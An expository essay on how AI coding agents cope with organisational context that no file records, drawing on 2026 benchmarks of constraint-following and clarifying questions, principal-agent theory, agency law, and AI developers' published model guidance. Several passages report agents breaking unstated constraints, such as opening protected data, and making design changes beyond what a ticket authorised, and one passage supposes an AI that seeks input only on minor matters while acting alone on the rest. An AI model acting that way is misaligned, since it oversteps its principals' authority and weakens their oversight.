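Researchers can include power relations in a benchmark by turning them into written rules. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) requires a team of agents to get approval from the code's owner and stay out of forbidden files. The software accepts an approval only after an agent has read the owner's policy. This is a useful test of whether agents respect authority, but at Golden Triangle, a company where divisions fought over an accounting system, no policy file would have shown who stood to lose power.

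Records of real pull requests have the same gap. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified 600 rejected pull requests written by agents and found only 24, or 4%, in which maintainers said they didn't want the feature, sometimes because it didn't fit the project's goals. The true share could be higher, because maintainers often don't explain why they reject a pull request. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), 38.8% of the rejected pull requests had no recorded reason. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on 717 pull requests read by hand, also warns that a rejection may reflect a reviewer's undocumented decision rather than a mistake by the agent.

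*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) identifies a few rejected changes that agents couldn't complete because the information they needed was in private data or another repository. Yu and colleagues accept that their scores may miss tacit or undocumented decisions. FeatureLoop comes closer to testing foresight because it reveals requirements in stages, but somebody wrote down those requirements too.

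A benchmark could also deliberately leave out a fact. For example, it could describe two companies with identical files, where only one company plans to sell a division. No agent could work out from the files which company has the plan, but the test could show whether an agent recognises that it doesn't know and asks, which is a different skill from inference.

### Whether recorded context predicts the rest

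One could reply that these tests still provide some evidence about how agents handle unwritten context, because the same skills help with both. An agent that searches the history carefully, notices when something looks deliberate and respects the constraints it knows about should also do better at the retailer. For example, it would be more likely to notice the ticket for a separate shipping database and take it seriously.

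This is plausible, and it makes low scores more informative than high ones. If an agent violates a constraint it has just been given, there is little reason to expect it to handle a hint about a possible sale any better. High scores are less reassuring because the tests' constraints are not a random sample of everything that matters. Reviewers readily write down that a function should catch only one kind of error, but they are much less likely to write that another director would object.

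Skills also don't always carry over between tasks that look similar. Among the four models that ran in SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests more than three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 50.20% of its patches met all applicable constraints, compared with 41.50% of Gemini's. If getting better at passing tests helps so little with constraints that reviewers wrote down, getting better at those constraints may not help much with an organisation's politics and plans.

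Some arithmetic shows how far the reply can go. Suppose an agent learns an unstated fact with probability a, and then acts on it correctly with probability u. Leaving aside lucky guesses, it succeeds with probability

a × u.

In SWE-Gate, where the researchers supplied the fact, GPT-5.5's u was at most about 0.7. Suppose a better model raises it to 0.95. For a convention visible in the code, a might be 0.8, so the chance of success would rise from 56% to 76%. For the retailer's secret sale, a might be 0.05, so the chance would rise from 3.5% to less than 5%.

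## Supplying the missing context and asking for it

The retailer can raise an agent's small chance of learning about the secret sale by putting the fact, or a rule that follows from it, where the agent will read it. The agent can also ask. Researchers tested both approaches in 2026, mostly with facts that were much easier to disclose than a secret sale.

### How written context reaches an agent

A context file is the simplest way to supply the missing context, because the whole file goes into the prompt at the start of every session. The drawback is that the agent then gets every instruction on every task, including irrelevant ones.

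A decision record is a short document that records one design decision, the reasons for it, and usually the rejected alternatives. Teams often keep these records in the repository as ordinary files, and an agent reads one only if a search finds it or the context file points to it. Ghimire and Damian cite earlier findings that decision records are rare in open-source projects and that language models are good at spotting violations of a recorded decision when the decision is visible in the code.

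Wikis, product plans and customer requests are usually stored outside the repository, so the agent needs a retrieval system to reach them. This is a separate program that indexes the documents and gives the agent a search tool. The agent sends a query, and the best-matching passages are added to the prompt like the output of any other command. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) uses "always on" for loading a whole context file into the prompt and "selective" for including only a hint about where to look.

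Selective retrieval keeps the prompt short, but it relies on the agent to make the right query. An agent fixing the postcode bug might search the retailer's documents for "postcode" or "address check", but it has no reason to search for "sale of shipping division".

### How accurate context files are

Written context is useful only if it is true. In a November 2026 study, Ghimire and Damian checked 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects against the code. They looked at path claims, which give the location of a file or folder, and dependency rules, which specify which parts of the system may import code from which others.

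The path claims were mostly right. Of 41,090 claims, about 5% pointed to something the researchers couldn't find, but many of these had been extracted incorrectly. The researchers estimated the real error rate at 2.2%, compared with 3.5% for the same projects' README files, which are written for people. When a code change made a claim wrong, developers corrected it 61% of the time, usually in the same commit.

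The dependency rules were less reliable. Of 184 rules, 33 (18%) were already broken when somebody wrote them, usually by older code, and nearly all stayed broken. Ghimire and Damian conclude that such rules often describe the architecture a team wants rather than the one it has. An agent that reads both such a rule and the code gets contradictory evidence about what the team does.

When existing code breaks a rule, giving the reason for the rule can resolve the contradiction. One illustrative rule forbids importing a library called moment and adds "we are replacing it". An agent that reads this reason can tell that the remaining imports are leftovers. Without it, the agent might conclude that nobody takes the rule seriously.

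New rule violations were rare. An exploratory comparison of 7,480 commits found only 14, too few to show a real difference between commits with traces of an agent (0.29% broke a rule) and the others (0.16%).

The 2.2% figure is probably too optimistic for claims about an organisation. A program can check whether a folder exists, but not whether billing and shipping have different directors. A developer who moves a folder is editing the repository and can correct the context file at the same time. When a company reorganises or calls off a sale, there may be no commit, and the people who know about the change may never have opened the context file.

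An error in a context file may also last longer than an error in a README. A person who can't find a folder the README mentions will probably ask somebody, but an agent reloads the same context file every session and tends to treat it as true.

### Whether context files improve the work

The most careful test of whether context files help found almost no effect on success. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written context files. Agents attempted each task with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file written by a coding agent. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder.

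The developers' files raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the generated files lowered it by 2 points. Neither change is distinguishable from chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files also raised costs by 23%, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used uv 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. But overviews of the repository did not help them find the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include only instructions that an agent needs and can't find elsewhere in the repository.

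That advice suits organisational context, which the repository lacks. But the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit from adding such context, because it defined success as passing tests. It also used a language model to rewrite each task as a detailed specification, which left less for a context file to add.

Earlier studies that Ghimire and Damian review give some reason to expect an effect on design. In one, the most helpful rules were prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". Another examined 160 updates to rule files and found that the affected code followed the rules more often afterwards. A third, however, found that agents follow instructions less well as a session goes on, so a warning about the address modules could have less effect by the time the agent reaches them.

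### An experiment with product decisions

In *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (May 2026), Dillon and Varanasi directly measured whether agents follow a team's decisions when they can look them up. They gave agents eight tasks on a small web application built for the study. They had recorded 15 decisions in Brief, a commercial tool that stores product decisions, customer requests and notes on competitors. Each task tested two or three of these decisions. Important decisions were worth more points, and the eight tasks were worth 41 points in total.

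In one task, the agent had to add a button for exporting data. The team had decided that every export must go through a function called withAuditLog so that the company could pass a data security audit. The function was in the code, but nothing there showed that it was required. Claude Code without Brief built a working export but didn't use the function.

Averaged over three runs, Claude Code earned 19 of the 41 points (46%) overall with access to the code alone and 39 (95%) with Brief. Claude Opus 4.6 did the planning and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the code.

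The comparison has serious weaknesses. Dillon and Varanasi work for the company that sells Brief. They also put the right decisions into the tool beforehand, whereas a real company's records would have gaps and contradictions.

Brief changed how the agent worked as well as the information it had. With Brief, the agent wrote a specification with explicit acceptance criteria before coding, and could consult Brief again while it worked. Dillon and Varanasi acknowledge that this probably accounts for part of the improvement. The agent also had 30 minutes per task with Brief, but five without it. Runs without Brief averaged about 5.1 minutes, so the time limit may have ended many of them early.

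They also claim in their summary that the agent without Brief followed every decision visible in the code, but their results table shows that it missed some. Adding up the weights of the missed decisions gives the following breakdown.

| Was the decision visible in the code? | Points lost without Brief |
|---|---|
| Yes | 5 |
| Partly | 12 |
| No | 5 |
| Total | 22 |

Less than a quarter of the lost points came from decisions the agent could not see. A more careful agent, or the same one with more time, might have earned some of the other 17 points from the code alone.

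The most useful feature for a company may be that the workflow of the agent with Brief routinely made 8 to 13 queries before each task, so the agent didn't have to suspect that context was missing. If the retailer's agents had to look up recorded decisions about every file they were about to change, they would find a note about the address modules even when the ticket was only about a postcode, provided somebody had written one.

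### What agents do when a request is incomplete

If nobody has written the note, the agent has to ask. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often agents ask and how much asking might help. Its 48 tasks are mostly office and administrative work on a computer, such as setting folder permissions or scheduling a meeting. Each task has a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints are vague or missing.

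They ran five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI and GLM 5.3) in four harnesses, the programs that surround a model and run its tools. With three attempts at every combination, this came to

48 tasks × 7 versions × 5 models × 4 harnesses × 3 attempts = 20,160 runs.

A run counted as complete if the agent did the required work. It counted as compliant if the agent broke none of the original constraints, including any that the researchers had removed from the request.

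| Version of the request | Complete | Compliant | Both | Runs in which the agent asked | Estimate of "both" if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
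| Vague constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Agents usually failed to finish without a clear goal, whereas without clear constraints they mainly broke the rules. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 percentage points but compliance by 73.0 points, averaged over the vague and missing versions.

The last column is an estimate because nobody answered the agents' questions. The researchers took each run in which the agent had asked something and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of that task. With a missing constraint, agents asked in 4.9% of runs, and their average success on the matching full versions was 64.8%, so the estimated gain is

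4.9% × 64.8% = 3.2 percentage points.

This estimate assumes that the answer would have supplied everything missing, and it ignores any rule the agent broke before asking. Even on these generous assumptions, asking would mostly have helped agents finish incomplete work, and the constraint violations would have remained. If every agent had asked, the estimated success rate by the same method would be 76.5%, which is the rate for full requests. So in this estimate, nearly all of the loss comes from runs where the agent never asked.

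The results for missing constraints need some caution because most of the constraints limit access to protected data and are not rules about design. In the paper's example of a missing constraint, the researchers deleted a ban on opening certain protected material and also told the agent to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that followed this advice could fail for having opened the protected material. The test's design therefore partly explains the success rate of zero.

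### Why a missing constraint rarely prompts a question

A missing goal is easier to notice than a missing constraint, because a request that lacks a constraint usually still looks complete. In one AM-BENCH task with a missing goal, the request gives a file's location and some restrictions but no instruction about what to do with the file, so the agent has an obvious reason to ask.

In an example from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses its age range and becomes a request for all users. The new request is sensible but wrong, and nothing in it shows that a limit is missing. The retailer's ticket, "Fix the postcode check in billing and shipping", also looks complete, so an agent could read it without wondering about the future of the shipping division.

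Pu and colleagues exclude such cases from their benchmark. They delete information from well-specified tasks, run agents on what is left, and drop any version where the agents consistently complete a different but valid task. The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether agents ask about gaps they have some chance of noticing.

Even then, models differed greatly in how readily they asked. Pu and colleagues found this on 100 altered programming tasks, in which models had a tool for asking a simulated user questions.

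| Model | Runs in which it asked | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts, without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% and 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 69% and 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% and 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% and 72% |

These models date from late 2025, and their successors may behave differently. The harness also affects how often agents ask. In AM-BENCH, agents running in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. A company can therefore change how often its agents ask by changing the harness, without waiting for a better model.

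Agents that do ask may stop too early. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on problems where the researchers knew how many facts were missing. When a logic problem lacked two facts, the models underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. They often answered before they had enough information, although they could solve the logic problems once they had all the facts. Telling them how many facts were missing only slightly improved their choice of which ones to ask for.

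These were puzzles, not programming tasks, but an agent could easily make the same mistake at the retailer. It might ask who owns the two address modules, learn that they belong to different teams, and ask nothing more, even though whether to merge them also depends on the sale.

### Which questions get useful answers

A question helps only if the answer matters and the person asked can give it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (April 2026) studied both conditions using bug reports and feature requests from real Python projects. They removed some information from each report, which cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7% across 700 altered reports. The agent ran on Seed OSS 36B, a fairly small open model.

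They then estimated which kinds of missing information mattered most. Error details, such as the exact message, ranked first, followed by guidance on how to implement the fix. The ranking is only indicative because the margins of error overlap.

The questions that users could answer tended to be about something specific they could see or copy, such as an error message or a version number. A typical user couldn't answer "What is the middleware execution order?", for example. Asking more questions did not steadily improve the results, partly because users could answer a smaller share of them.

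Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model that does nothing but ask questions before the agent starts work.

| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. When the researchers trained it without a reward for answerable questions, the agent solved 24.4% of tasks, barely more than with no questions. They suggest that useless exchanges clutter the prompt and make the agent's work worse.

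Their definition of "answerable" works poorly for questions about organisational context. A question counts as answerable only if the answer appears in the full bug report, which GPT-5 uses to reply as the simulated user. Bug reports almost never mention who controls a module or what the board is planning. A question about the shipping division would therefore count as unanswerable, and a model trained with this reward would learn not to ask it. That makes sense when the user is a stranger who noticed a bug, but not when the agent works inside the retailer, where a few people know the answer.

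### From answers to working software

An agent that gets good answers to its questions may still not build a good program. In *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a short, vague product request and has to build the whole program. Each of the 480 tasks is based on a real open-source project, and the agent can ask a simulated user up to 16 questions. This user can reveal only requirements that the researchers wrote down in advance, at most three per answer, and gives a stock reply to any question that doesn't match any of them.

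The six models uncovered between 44% and 74% of the hidden requirements. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most test cases, at 38.2%. GPT-5.5 passed slightly fewer, although it uncovered more requirements than Opus 4.8 (73.7% against 69.6%).

Peng and colleagues also gave the agents all the recoverable answers at the start, so they didn't have to ask for anything. Four of the six models still did worse than with a single coherent specification. Separate answers seem harder to use than the same information in an organised document.

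More questions didn't solve this. The researchers varied the limit for one model, GLM 5.1, on 50 smaller projects.

| Questions allowed | Hidden requirements uncovered | Test cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57.9% | 22.9% |
| 16 | 63.8% | 37.4% |
| 24 | 71.4% | 34.4% |

The small drop at the end may be chance, but the extra requirements clearly didn't produce the improvement one would expect.

Putting a set of example inputs and expected outputs in the agent's workspace as files it could run helped much more, raising the same model's pass rate from 37.4% to 61.8%. The agent could have obtained the same examples by asking, but with the files it could check its work immediately and didn't have to piece the examples together from a conversation.

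The retailer could use this idea without revealing its plans. Once somebody has told an agent that the address modules must stay separate, a developer can add a test that fails whenever billing code imports shipping code, or the reverse. Ghimire and Damian cite earlier research in which teams that ran such checks automatically could catch and fix violations before each release. The test would not stop an agent from moving both copies into a third, shared module unless the developer had written it to check for that too.

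### What questions cost

Every question interrupts somebody, and the work may have to wait for the reply. Pu and colleagues add that too many questions make people trust an agent less. They tried to influence this trade-off by varying what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about its user over 300 runs of tool-using tasks. When told that the user was waiting to help, the model asked 266 questions, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only if necessary, it asked fewer than half as many questions (124) and still got about two-thirds of the improvement (16.7 points).

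Some models ask unnecessary questions more often than others. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, a language model judged the agents' questions and found unnecessary ones in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained questions, compared with 8% of such runs by Gemini 3 Flash. If an agent asks about everything, its users may also start answering without thinking, which would do the most harm when it asks one of its rare questions about an organisational fact.

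In these tests, the simulated user has the missing information because the researchers removed it from the task and gave it to the user. A developer who assigns a real ticket may not have the information the agent needs.

Suppose the agent puts the chance of a sale at 15% and asks whether there are any plans to sell the shipping division. The person replies, "Not that I know of." How much this should reassure the agent depends on how likely the person would be to know about a sale and mention it. If that chance is q, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of

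0.15 × (1 − q) ÷ (0.15 × (1 − q) + 0.85).

With some invented values for q, the results are as follows.

| Who answers | Chance that they would know and mention it | New estimate of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| The developer who assigned the ticket | 2% | 14.7% |
| The head of billing | 50% | 8.1% |
| The finance director | 90% | 1.7% |

With the earlier figures for the retailer, merging the modules is worthwhile only if the chance of a sale is below 10%. The developer's answer should hardly affect the decision, but the same answer from the finance director would settle it. However, the director might be forbidden to discuss a sale, which would bring q close to zero. A denial from the director would then be no more informative than one from the developer.

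An agent that saves what it learns could do lasting damage if it treats every answer as equally reliable. It might write "no plans to sell shipping" in the context file after talking to the developer. Later sessions would load that line as a fact about the company, with no sign that it came from someone who wasn't in a position to know.

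## Acting for an organisation the agent cannot observe

The agent with the postcode ticket may never find anyone who can tell it about the sale, but it still has to decide what to do with the two address modules. Economists would treat this as a delegation problem, in which an agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation it works for. In the usual version, the principal can't observe the agent. For example, an employer can't see how hard a travelling salesperson works, so it pays commission.

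A coding agent's situation is nearly the reverse, because the retailer can log every command the agent runs but the agent can't observe the retailer. Commission wouldn't help, because the agent doesn't know what the retailer wants.

### Why instructions leave gaps

Writing better instructions can only partly solve this problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why by comparing the goals people give AI systems with the contracts they make with each other. A complete contract would specify what happens in every possible situation, and economists and lawyers have long accepted that people can't normally write one. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas at $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

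Most of the reasons that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect from contract theory also apply to the retailer's ticket.

| Why contracts leave things out | How it could happen with the postcode ticket |
|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | The developer didn't expect the agent to consider a merge |
| Writing it down costs too much | Explaining the reporting lines would take longer than fixing the bug |
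| Nobody can describe or check it clearly | No test can show that a change "respects the departments" |
| The parties expect to settle it later | The developer plans to deal with any problems in review |
| Mentioning it would reveal a secret | The board doesn't want the staff to know about the sale |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are less sure that the strategic reasons, such as secrecy, carry over to AI, because nobody bargains with a machine over its goals. But the retailer's employees can also read the agent's instructions, so the board has the same reason to withhold information.

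People cope with incomplete contracts because laws and customs fill the gaps. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention it, but the worker walks around the vase, knowing that others would blame anyone who broke it. Lawyers call such an unwritten obligation an implied term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need a similar ability to predict what a community would condemn, and that nobody could simply program in all of the community's norms.

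Language models have since learned a great deal about such norms from text. This helps with vases, because almost everyone agrees about them, but less with the address modules, because software engineers in general would approve of the merge and only a few people at the retailer would object.

The way a company judges its agents can make the gaps worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by Holmstrom and Milgrom on jobs where an employer can measure only some of the tasks. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Likewise, if the retailer judges its agents by tickets closed, it may get more closed tickets but designs that suit it less well. How much this happens with coding agents is an open question, but whether code passes tests is easier to measure than whether it suits the organisation.

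### Who the agent works for

"What the retailer wants" is also a simplification. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a company as a coalition whose members want different things and bargain over its goals. They thought that companies rarely resolve these conflicts completely. A company often attends to one goal for a while and then to another, so its goals can be inconsistent without anyone having to confront it. The retailer might tell its engineers to cut maintenance costs in the spring and to make shipping easier to sell in the autumn.

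Even a group that votes may have no single view for an agent to discover. Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this problem in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose three directors agree that the address modules should be merged only if a sale is unlikely and the departments can work on shared code.

| | Is a sale unlikely? | Can the departments share code? | Merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
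| Billing director | Yes | No | No |
| Shipping director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

An agent that asked the directors about the two reasons would find a majority for each and merge the modules, while an agent that asked only about the merge would find a majority against it. Either agent would have reported the directors' views accurately. The company needs a procedure for deciding which vote counts, and the agent can't deduce one from the directors' opinions.

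Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that there is no coherent way to rank outcomes for society as a whole using only each person's view of their own welfare. Somebody therefore has to judge which values to pursue, and the result will conflict with some people's values.

The developer who assigns a ticket speaks for the company only on some matters. They can ask for a bug fix but probably have no right to commit two departments to sharing code. An agent can understand exactly what the developer wants and still do something the developer had no authority to request.

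Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. A reviewer has formal authority over an agent's pull request, but if the request contains 10,000 lines and the reviewer approves it after reading 200, the agent has made most of the design decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's model, one reason a principal might accept this is that an agent that expects to be overruled has less incentive to learn about its surroundings. That applies to an employee who gets discouraged, but probably not to a coding agent, which will search the repository again for the next ticket if its instructions tell it to.

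### What the law allows an agent to infer

Courts have long had to decide what an agent could reasonably believe its principal wanted. The American Law Institute, a body of US lawyers, judges and scholars, summarises the rules in its Restatement (Third) of Agency. The teaching text *Agency* (Open Casebook, 2025) reproduces section 2.02, on an agent's actual authority.

Under this section, an agent may do what the principal has expressly or implicitly asked for, and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. The agent's authority depends on how it reasonably understands those objectives when it decides how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the instruction is read as a reasonable person in the agent's position would read it, given the circumstances the agent has notice of.

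For instance, someone who agrees to drive a package across the country can buy petrol at the principal's expense. Someone hired to buy rare books can sign a purchase agreement, but not one that also waives the principal's right to sue the seller over an unrelated injury. In *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), the court held that a lawyer hired for tax and estate planning lacked authority when signing an arbitration agreement in a hospital's admission form.

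For the postcode ticket, the rule clearly allows the agent to correct both copies and update their tests. Merging the copies is harder to justify, because the agent can fix the bug without doing so. If the ticket had said "clean up the address code", merging them would be much easier to defend, even though the sale would be just as likely.

The rule's test is whether the agent's reading was reasonable, and a reasonable reading can still be wrong. An agent that merged the modules under the broader ticket, with no hint of a sale, might have acted within its authority and still caused weeks of work for the company. A comment asking people to consult the head of billing would change this, because the agent would then have notice of an objection. Whether the agent has notice is less clear if the comment is in a file it could have opened but didn't. An agent that can search a whole repository in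 minutes has less excuse than a person would for missing the comment.

This is only an analogy. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another, and a coding agent isn't a legal person. The rules also concern whether an agent's acts bind its principal, and even a foolish act can be binding.

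### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The companies that make coding agents have written their own rules for filling gaps. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which Anthropic published and uses to train its Claude models, relies heavily on comparing Claude to a new employee. If an airline told a new employee not to discuss the weather with customers, the instruction would look odd, but the employee would guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays. Claude should likewise follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one, and should require more context the more harm the instruction could do.

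This generosity applies to instructions, and nobody instructed the agent to keep the address modules apart. An agent could also assume that anything odd in existing code might have a business reason, which would protect the retailer's modules. But oddities get into code by accident far more easily than into instructions, so this assumption would be wrong more often.

For requests themselves, Askell and colleagues distinguish several things Claude should consider:

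- the immediate desire, read neither too literally nor too liberally;
- the final goal, which is usually working software, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them;
- background preferences that the user might never think to mention, such as staying with the same programming language.

Claude should avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask when a request is truly ambiguous. An agent following this advice on the postcode ticket would fix both copies and mention the duplication without removing it.

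OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to what people intend. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage on how to balance the two. According to that passage, a model that follows only the literal words fails when users haven't foreseen something, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. The model should therefore consider how a user might respond to new information and raise that information with them, but not treat its prediction of the user's decision as a decision already made.

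Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the developer would approve merging the address modules after hearing the arguments. Under the Model Spec, it should present the arguments and let the developer choose.

OpenAI also expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to identify which of their actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask about those where appropriate. Sorting an agent's decisions this way is useful because it separates correcting the postcode check, which is right under almost any assumption about the retailer, from merging the modules, which is right only under some.

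The three standards mostly agree about the postcode ticket but are less helpful about whose intent counts. The Restatement starts with a principal who has expressed some wish. Under Anthropic's constitution, whether someone is an operator (who builds a service on Claude) or a user depends on their role in the conversation. So the developer using the tool is a principal, while the head of billing, who has never opened it, may appear only in a document. Claude should treat any instructions in that document as information, not as commands. It can still give that information a lot of weight, but the conversation alone doesn't show which director makes the final decision.

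Both companies' texts also describe intended behaviour. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Merge, leave or ask

The agent can calculate when to act on its guess. It already has a probability for each explanation of the duplication, based on finding that the two copies have different listed owners. Suppose merging the copies saves five days of work if the duplication is an accident, adds ten days if the teams want separation, and adds 40 days if the company plans a sale. These figures are invented, as is the evidence behind the probabilities.

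| Explanation | Probability | Result of merging | Probability × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.37 | +5 days | +1.8 days |
| Two teams, no planned sale | 0.53 | −10 days | −5.3 days |
| Planned sale | 0.11 | −40 days | −4.2 days |
| Total | 1.00 (before rounding) | | −7.6 days |

Merging loses 7.6 days on average. Leaving the modules alone gives zero, which is the baseline. If the agent asks someone who knows the answer, it can merge when the duplication is an accident and leave the modules alone otherwise. If the question takes half a day of people's time, the average result is

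0.37 × 5 − 0.5 = about +1.3 days.

Asking is therefore best only if the answer is reliable. Suppose the person always recognises an accident but sometimes wrongly approves a merge. If they do this in more than about 14% of cases where the modules should stay separate, asking is worse than leaving the modules alone. A confident developer who knows little about the other department could easily be wrong that often.

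The agent also doesn't need to ask when it is fairly sure. If "two teams" stays five times as likely as "planned sale", a mistaken merge loses 15 days on average. Asking is then the best choice when the probability of an accident is between 10% and about 97%. The agent should merge above that range and leave the modules alone below it. Two more traces like the list of owners would lower the probability of an accident to 4%, so the agent could leave the modules alone without asking. Searching the history a little longer may take less time than interrupting somebody.

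Learning whether a sale is planned would not change the agent's decision here. If it learned that no sale was planned, the probability of an accident would be 41% and that of "two teams" 59%, and merging the modules would still lose 3.8 days on average. If it learned that a sale was planned, it would also leave the modules alone. The agent needs to know whether the duplication was an accident, and an ordinary engineer in billing may well remember.

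But the three explanations leave out the case in which the duplication started as an accident and has since become useful. The billing engineer would then truthfully say that nobody planned it, while the board prepares to sell shipping. After that answer, merging is the better choice only if the remaining chance of a sale is below one in nine, so the board's secret matters again.

### What caution costs

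An agent can also be cautious without asking. It can make the smallest change that does the job, make changes that people can easily undo, or state its assumptions in the pull request so that someone can correct them. The same stakes and probabilities, with some further invented assumptions, allow a rough comparison of these policies.

| Policy | Further assumption | Average result |
|---|---|---|
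| Merge | None | −7.6 days |
| Merge in a way that is easy to undo | People notice every mistake early, and each costs two days | +0.6 days |
| Merge in a way that is easy to undo | The same, but nobody notices the conflict with a sale until it costs 40 days | −3.4 days |
| Leave the modules alone | None | 0 days |
| Leave them alone and mention the duplication | The note costs a tenth of a day and leads to the right decision 30% of the time | +0.5 days |
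| Ask before deciding | The answer is always right | +1.3 days |
| Ask before deciding | The person wrongly approves 20% of the merges they should refuse | −0.6 days |

A reversible change is useful only if somebody discovers the mistake while it is still easy to reverse. If an agent merges two modules in a single commit, they are easy to split again the next day. A year later, other code may depend on the merged module, and the single commit no longer makes the change much easier to undo. People tend to discover organisational mistakes late, so reversibility protects against them less well than against a faulty calculation.

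Stating assumptions takes little effort, but it helps only if someone who knows about the two departments reads the note. If an agent lists twenty assumptions in every pull request, reviewers will soon skip the list. The most useful note is short and concerns a decision that could go either way, for example "I kept both copies because they have different owners; if that isn't intentional, they could be merged."

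Leaving the modules alone can forgo savings, which the table doesn't show because it uses that choice as the baseline. Askell and colleagues write more generally that, for Anthropic, "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'". Suppose the retailer has fifty pairs of duplicated modules like this one. About 18 of them would be accidental duplicates, and an agent that left them all alone would forgo about 92 days of savings. Asking about every pair would take 25 days and still leave the company 67 days better off.

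"Make the smallest change" can also be bad advice in a single case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield vary the story of the boxes and the vase so that minimising the impact on the room isn't clearly right. The boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to the patients, who would believe that breaking it made their recovery less likely. At the retailer, an urgent security flaw in both address modules might justify a large shared fix that would be reckless for a postcode change.

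Caution also favours some groups over others, because the existing code usually suits whoever had power when it was written. At Golden Triangle, leaving each division's ledgers alone would have helped the divisions, while combining them into one database would have helped headquarters. Asking has the same problem, because the agent has to choose whom to ask. If it always asks a module's listed owner, every owner can block changes that would benefit the rest of the company.

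When a decision affects two departments, the agent could ask someone responsible for both and include each department's objections. This takes longer, and that person may know less about the code, so it is worth doing for a merge that could take up 40 days but excessive for renaming a function.

Asking many questions also doesn't show that an agent is cautious. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether a powerful AI's willingness to seek human input could be a sign that it shares its designer's goals. They conclude that counting requests probably isn't enough, because the AI could ask about things that hardly matter to it and act alone on the rest. A coding agent could also ask mostly about minor things without any scheming, because small technical questions are easier to think of than questions about departments.

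### Two deleted databases

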